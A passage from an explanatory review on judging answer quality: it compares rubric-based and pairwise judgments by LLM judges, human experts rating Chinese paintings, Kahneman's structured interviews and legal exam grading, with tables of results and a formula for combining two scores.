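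Criteria can also make a comparison worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a judge to decide whether to trust a rubric before using it. They started with 5,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-supplied preferences. For each pair, a small model wrote 16 rubrics, and the researchers measured how each rubric changed the model's confidence in the preferred answer.

Suppose that without a rubric, the model gives the preferred answer a 60% chance of being better. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% is misleading, because the model now chooses the wrong answer. One that lowers it to 55% is neither. For each pair of answers, the researchers kept the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. They trained one copy of the model to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and a second copy to label a rubric as helpful or misleading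 and then choose an answer. If the second copy labels a rubric misleading, it compares the answers again without it.

The table shows average accuracy on four tests for judges built from two models.

| Method | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Same judge, rubrics written by the original small model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Same judge, rubrics written by a 32-billion-parameter model | 70.4% | 78.4% |
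| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Self-written rubrics lowered Tulu3's accuracy and raised Qwen3's slightly. C2 improved on the judge without rubrics for both models. With C2, Qwen3 matched the results of using rubrics from a model four times its size, but Tulu3 remained 12 points behind. Kawabata and Sugawara's claim that C2 lets an 8-billion-parameter model do this is therefore true only for Qwen3.

Whether a rubric helped depended on its quality. On 300 difficult pairs, Qwen3 was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated good, and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated poor. GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the "good" rubrics may have helped just by pointing to the right answer.

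Poor rubrics also lowered C2's score less than the ordinary judge's. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen3 judge's score fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, however, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good, as Tulu3 seemed to reject some useful ones.

The misleading examples were essential for the weaker model, Tulu3. When it was trained without them, it averaged 60.9% on three of the tests, slightly below the 61.4% for the judge without rubrics. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much computation as a single judgment without a rubric, but it still scored about two to three points higher when the judge without rubrics used the same amount of computation to take repeated votes.

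*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of LLM judges for research agents, also found that the effect of a rubric depends on the judge and the task. Checking a report in small sections consistently helped judges find errors, but adding rubric dimensions could confuse judges that had trouble with long texts or gave unstable scores.

### Do more accurate judges train better models?

Both teams also used their judges for training. Jia and colleagues trained the same in-house model with three different rewards and kept the other settings fixed. To save time, their system randomly picks one answer from each group and compares the others with it. In a group of 16, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

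| Reward used in training | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 68.4 |
| Same principles, answers scored separately | 69.4 |
| Same principles, answers compared on each criterion | 71.3 |

The combined method gave the best average, but most of its gain came from one test. The score rose from 43.8 to 54.4 on JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model grades writing. Without that test, the average improvement over the conventional reward model shrinks from 2.9 points to about 1.0. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell from 82.2 to 81.2.

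Kawabata and Sugawara used their judges to choose among eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, then trained models on the resulting preferences with DPO. Tulu3 had a length-adjusted win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when trained with C2, compared with 19.0% when trained with the judge that used no rubrics. For Qwen3, the figures were 40.9% and 38.2%.

C2 improved the Qwen3 judge's accuracy slightly more than the Tulu3 judge's (3.8 points against 3.3), yet Qwen3 gained less than half as much from training. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that Qwen3's answers to a given prompt varied less, which would leave a better judge with fewer good answers to choose from. The benefit of a more accurate judge therefore also depends on the answers available. Language models judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, so human judges might see a smaller or larger improvement.

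### Using ratings to give preferences a scale

The judges in those studies were language models. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* collected both kinds of judgment from people, using 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five experts in each category rated its paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The same experts then compared pairs of the paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed.

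Each of these ratings, such as a 4 for artistic conception, is an expert's holistic judgment of one broad quality. A checklist rubric would instead list criteria that a marker could check, such as "uses at least three shades of ink." The study therefore shows how ratings and comparisons can work together, but not whether a detailed rubric would help.

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, where 1 means that everyone ranks the paintings in the same order. It averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. For five experts, the average rank correlation between any two of them is:

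$$\bar r=\frac{5W-1}{4}$$

Preferences scored 0.74 and ratings 0.62. Preferences did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

Each expert made 3,060 comparisons but only 250 ratings, so the preferences contained much more data. The researchers report that preferences kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. Some of the remaining gap may come from the five-point rating scale, because an expert who rates 50 paintings on it has to give many of them the same score.

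The ratings supplied the absolute level that preferences lack. The team selected "anchors", which were paintings at different levels whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. They then converted each painting's preference score $q$ into a score from 1 to 5:

$$\hat s=1+\frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The anchors determine $a$ and $b$. Suppose one anchor has a preference score of 0 and a rating of 3, and another has a preference score of 1.1 and a rating of 4. Then $a$ is about 1 and $b$ is 0, so a painting with a preference score of 2 gets about 4.5.

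The team tested the combined scores by calculating them with two methods, one based on Elo and the other on a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995. Their scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 without.

This shows that the anchors make the scores depend less on the choice of formula. It doesn't show that the combined scores are more accurate, because both methods used the same preferences and anchors. The study has no outside standard for a painting's quality, so it supports combining the signals only by showing that preferences gave a more consistent order and ratings gave that order a meaningful scale.

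The researchers also used the idea to train an image model without human labels. The model compared paintings, and the researchers converted its choices into scores from 1 to 5. Training on these scores raised the model's average rank correlation with the experts' combined scores from 0.504 to 0.709. Training on the model's own direct ratings gave 0.557, and training on its majority choices gave 0.628.

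### Leaving the overall judgment until last

An expert can also score separate qualities and then judge the whole. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described trying this in Duke's podcast interview *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. In the mid-1950s, the Israeli army asked him to design an interview for combat recruits. Its interviewers had been talking to recruits freely and then giving an overall score. Kahneman had just read Meehl's book on statistical prediction, so he told them to ask factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and score each trait before moving to the next.

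The interviewers objected, and one told Kahneman, "You are turning us into robots." He compromised by letting them close their eyes after giving the six scores and rate how good a soldier the recruit would be. The army later found that the new interview was clearly better than the old one at predicting recruits' performance. To Kahneman's surprise, the intuitive rating was as accurate as the average of the six scores and added information to it, so the army used both in the final score.

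This is evidence for combining the two judgments, because the army could check them against what happened later. But neither Kahneman's recollection in the podcast nor the later article about his method gives the size of the improvement. Because the interviewers rated recruits one at a time, the result supports adding a holistic judgment, but not necessarily a pairwise preference.

Kahneman thought it was crucial for interviewers to score the traits before forming an overall view. In an ordinary interview, they form an impression quickly and spend the remaining time justifying it. Scoring the traits first makes them gather evidence before they judge, which should also reduce halo effects.

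Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony later adapted the interview for business in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. In their "mediating assessments protocol", decision makers choose a few key qualities in advance, use the facts to assess each one independently, and discuss the overall decision only after completing the assessments. A board considering a takeover might rate the likely savings, the hidden liabilities and the target's management before anyone says whether to buy. The board can stop early if it discovers something decisive, such as fraud.

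The protocol leaves out fixed weights because executives tend to reject formulas and because the qualities may interact. This gives intuition more influence than Dawes's research would justify.

One venture capital firm adopted the protocol and added comparisons within each assessment. To rate a founder's technical skills, its investors ask which founders they have already met are at a similar level. Members of the firm said the process saved time and led to better decisions on several investments, but Lovallo and his co-authors say its quantitative effects will take years to assess. Their main evidence comes from dozens of studies of job interviews, which found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions.

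The final judgment probably adds information only if the judge sees the original work as well as the separate scores. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested LLM judges that wrote an assessment of two answers and then chose between them using only that assessment, so any detail missing from it could not affect the choice. The paper reports that this made their judgments worse.

### Comparing exam answers with a rubric in hand

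In law, the evidence for combining a rubric with comparison is weaker. *SoK*, the review of legal grading, cites a test in which GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from American exams. Its grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a simple prompt. Having it compare scripts using the rubric gave no further improvement.

Jia and colleagues did find a benefit from comparison, but their judge derived its criteria from general principles. The law professors had written rubrics for the exact questions, so comparison may have had less to add. The professors may also have used those rubrics to decide the grades that GPT-5 was meant to match.

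According to the review, nobody has yet tested a legal grading system in which a judge compares each script with reference scripts of known quality and gives a reason for every criterion. Such a system might keep the sensitivity of comparison while giving students an absolute grade and an explanation.

Another option is to reserve a few rubric points for an overall judgment. German examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from their model answer. The review therefore accepts a design that lets examiners award up to a tenth of the points for qualities such as an unforeseen but sound solution, as long as they write down the reason. Examiners can then reward something the rubric missed, and the limit prevents a general impression from determining the whole grade.

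### When should a second judgment help?

A second judgment is most useful when it is reasonably accurate and makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two scores correlate with true quality at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $\rho$. If a developer puts them on the same scale and averages them, the combined score's correlation with quality is:

$$r_{\text{combined}}=\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

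| First score | Second score | Correlation between them | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

In the first row, which resembles Kahneman's interview, the scores are equally accurate and overlap only partly, so averaging them helps. In the second, the scores overlap heavily, and the gain almost disappears. In the third, the second score is so inaccurate that the average is worse than the first score alone. With the same overlap, the second score would need a correlation with quality of at least 0.29 for averaging to help. The self-written rubrics that lowered Tulu3's accuracy show a similar problem, although C2's judge uses a rubric to guide its choice instead of averaging two scores.

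The two methods should complement each other on the isotretinoin replies. Both replies can lose points on a rubric for failing to ask about pregnancy, which a comparison would miss because they share the omission. A physician comparing the replies can reject the one that recommends vitamin A supplements, even though no rubric criterion mentions supplements.

Combining rubric scores with a pairwise preference adds nothing if the preference comes from those scores. Xie and colleagues show that two answers' scores on the same rubric are enough to calculate which answer wins, so counting that preference as a separate signal would only give the rubric more influence.

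A bias that both signals share is harder to detect. If a rubric gives extra points for added detail and the experts also prefer longer answers, the two signals will often agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that both are right. Averaging them won't remove the bias, and testing the combined score against more preferences from the same experts won't reveal it, because those preferences favour length too. To check for this bias, a developer could repeat JudgmentBench's length test on the combined score.
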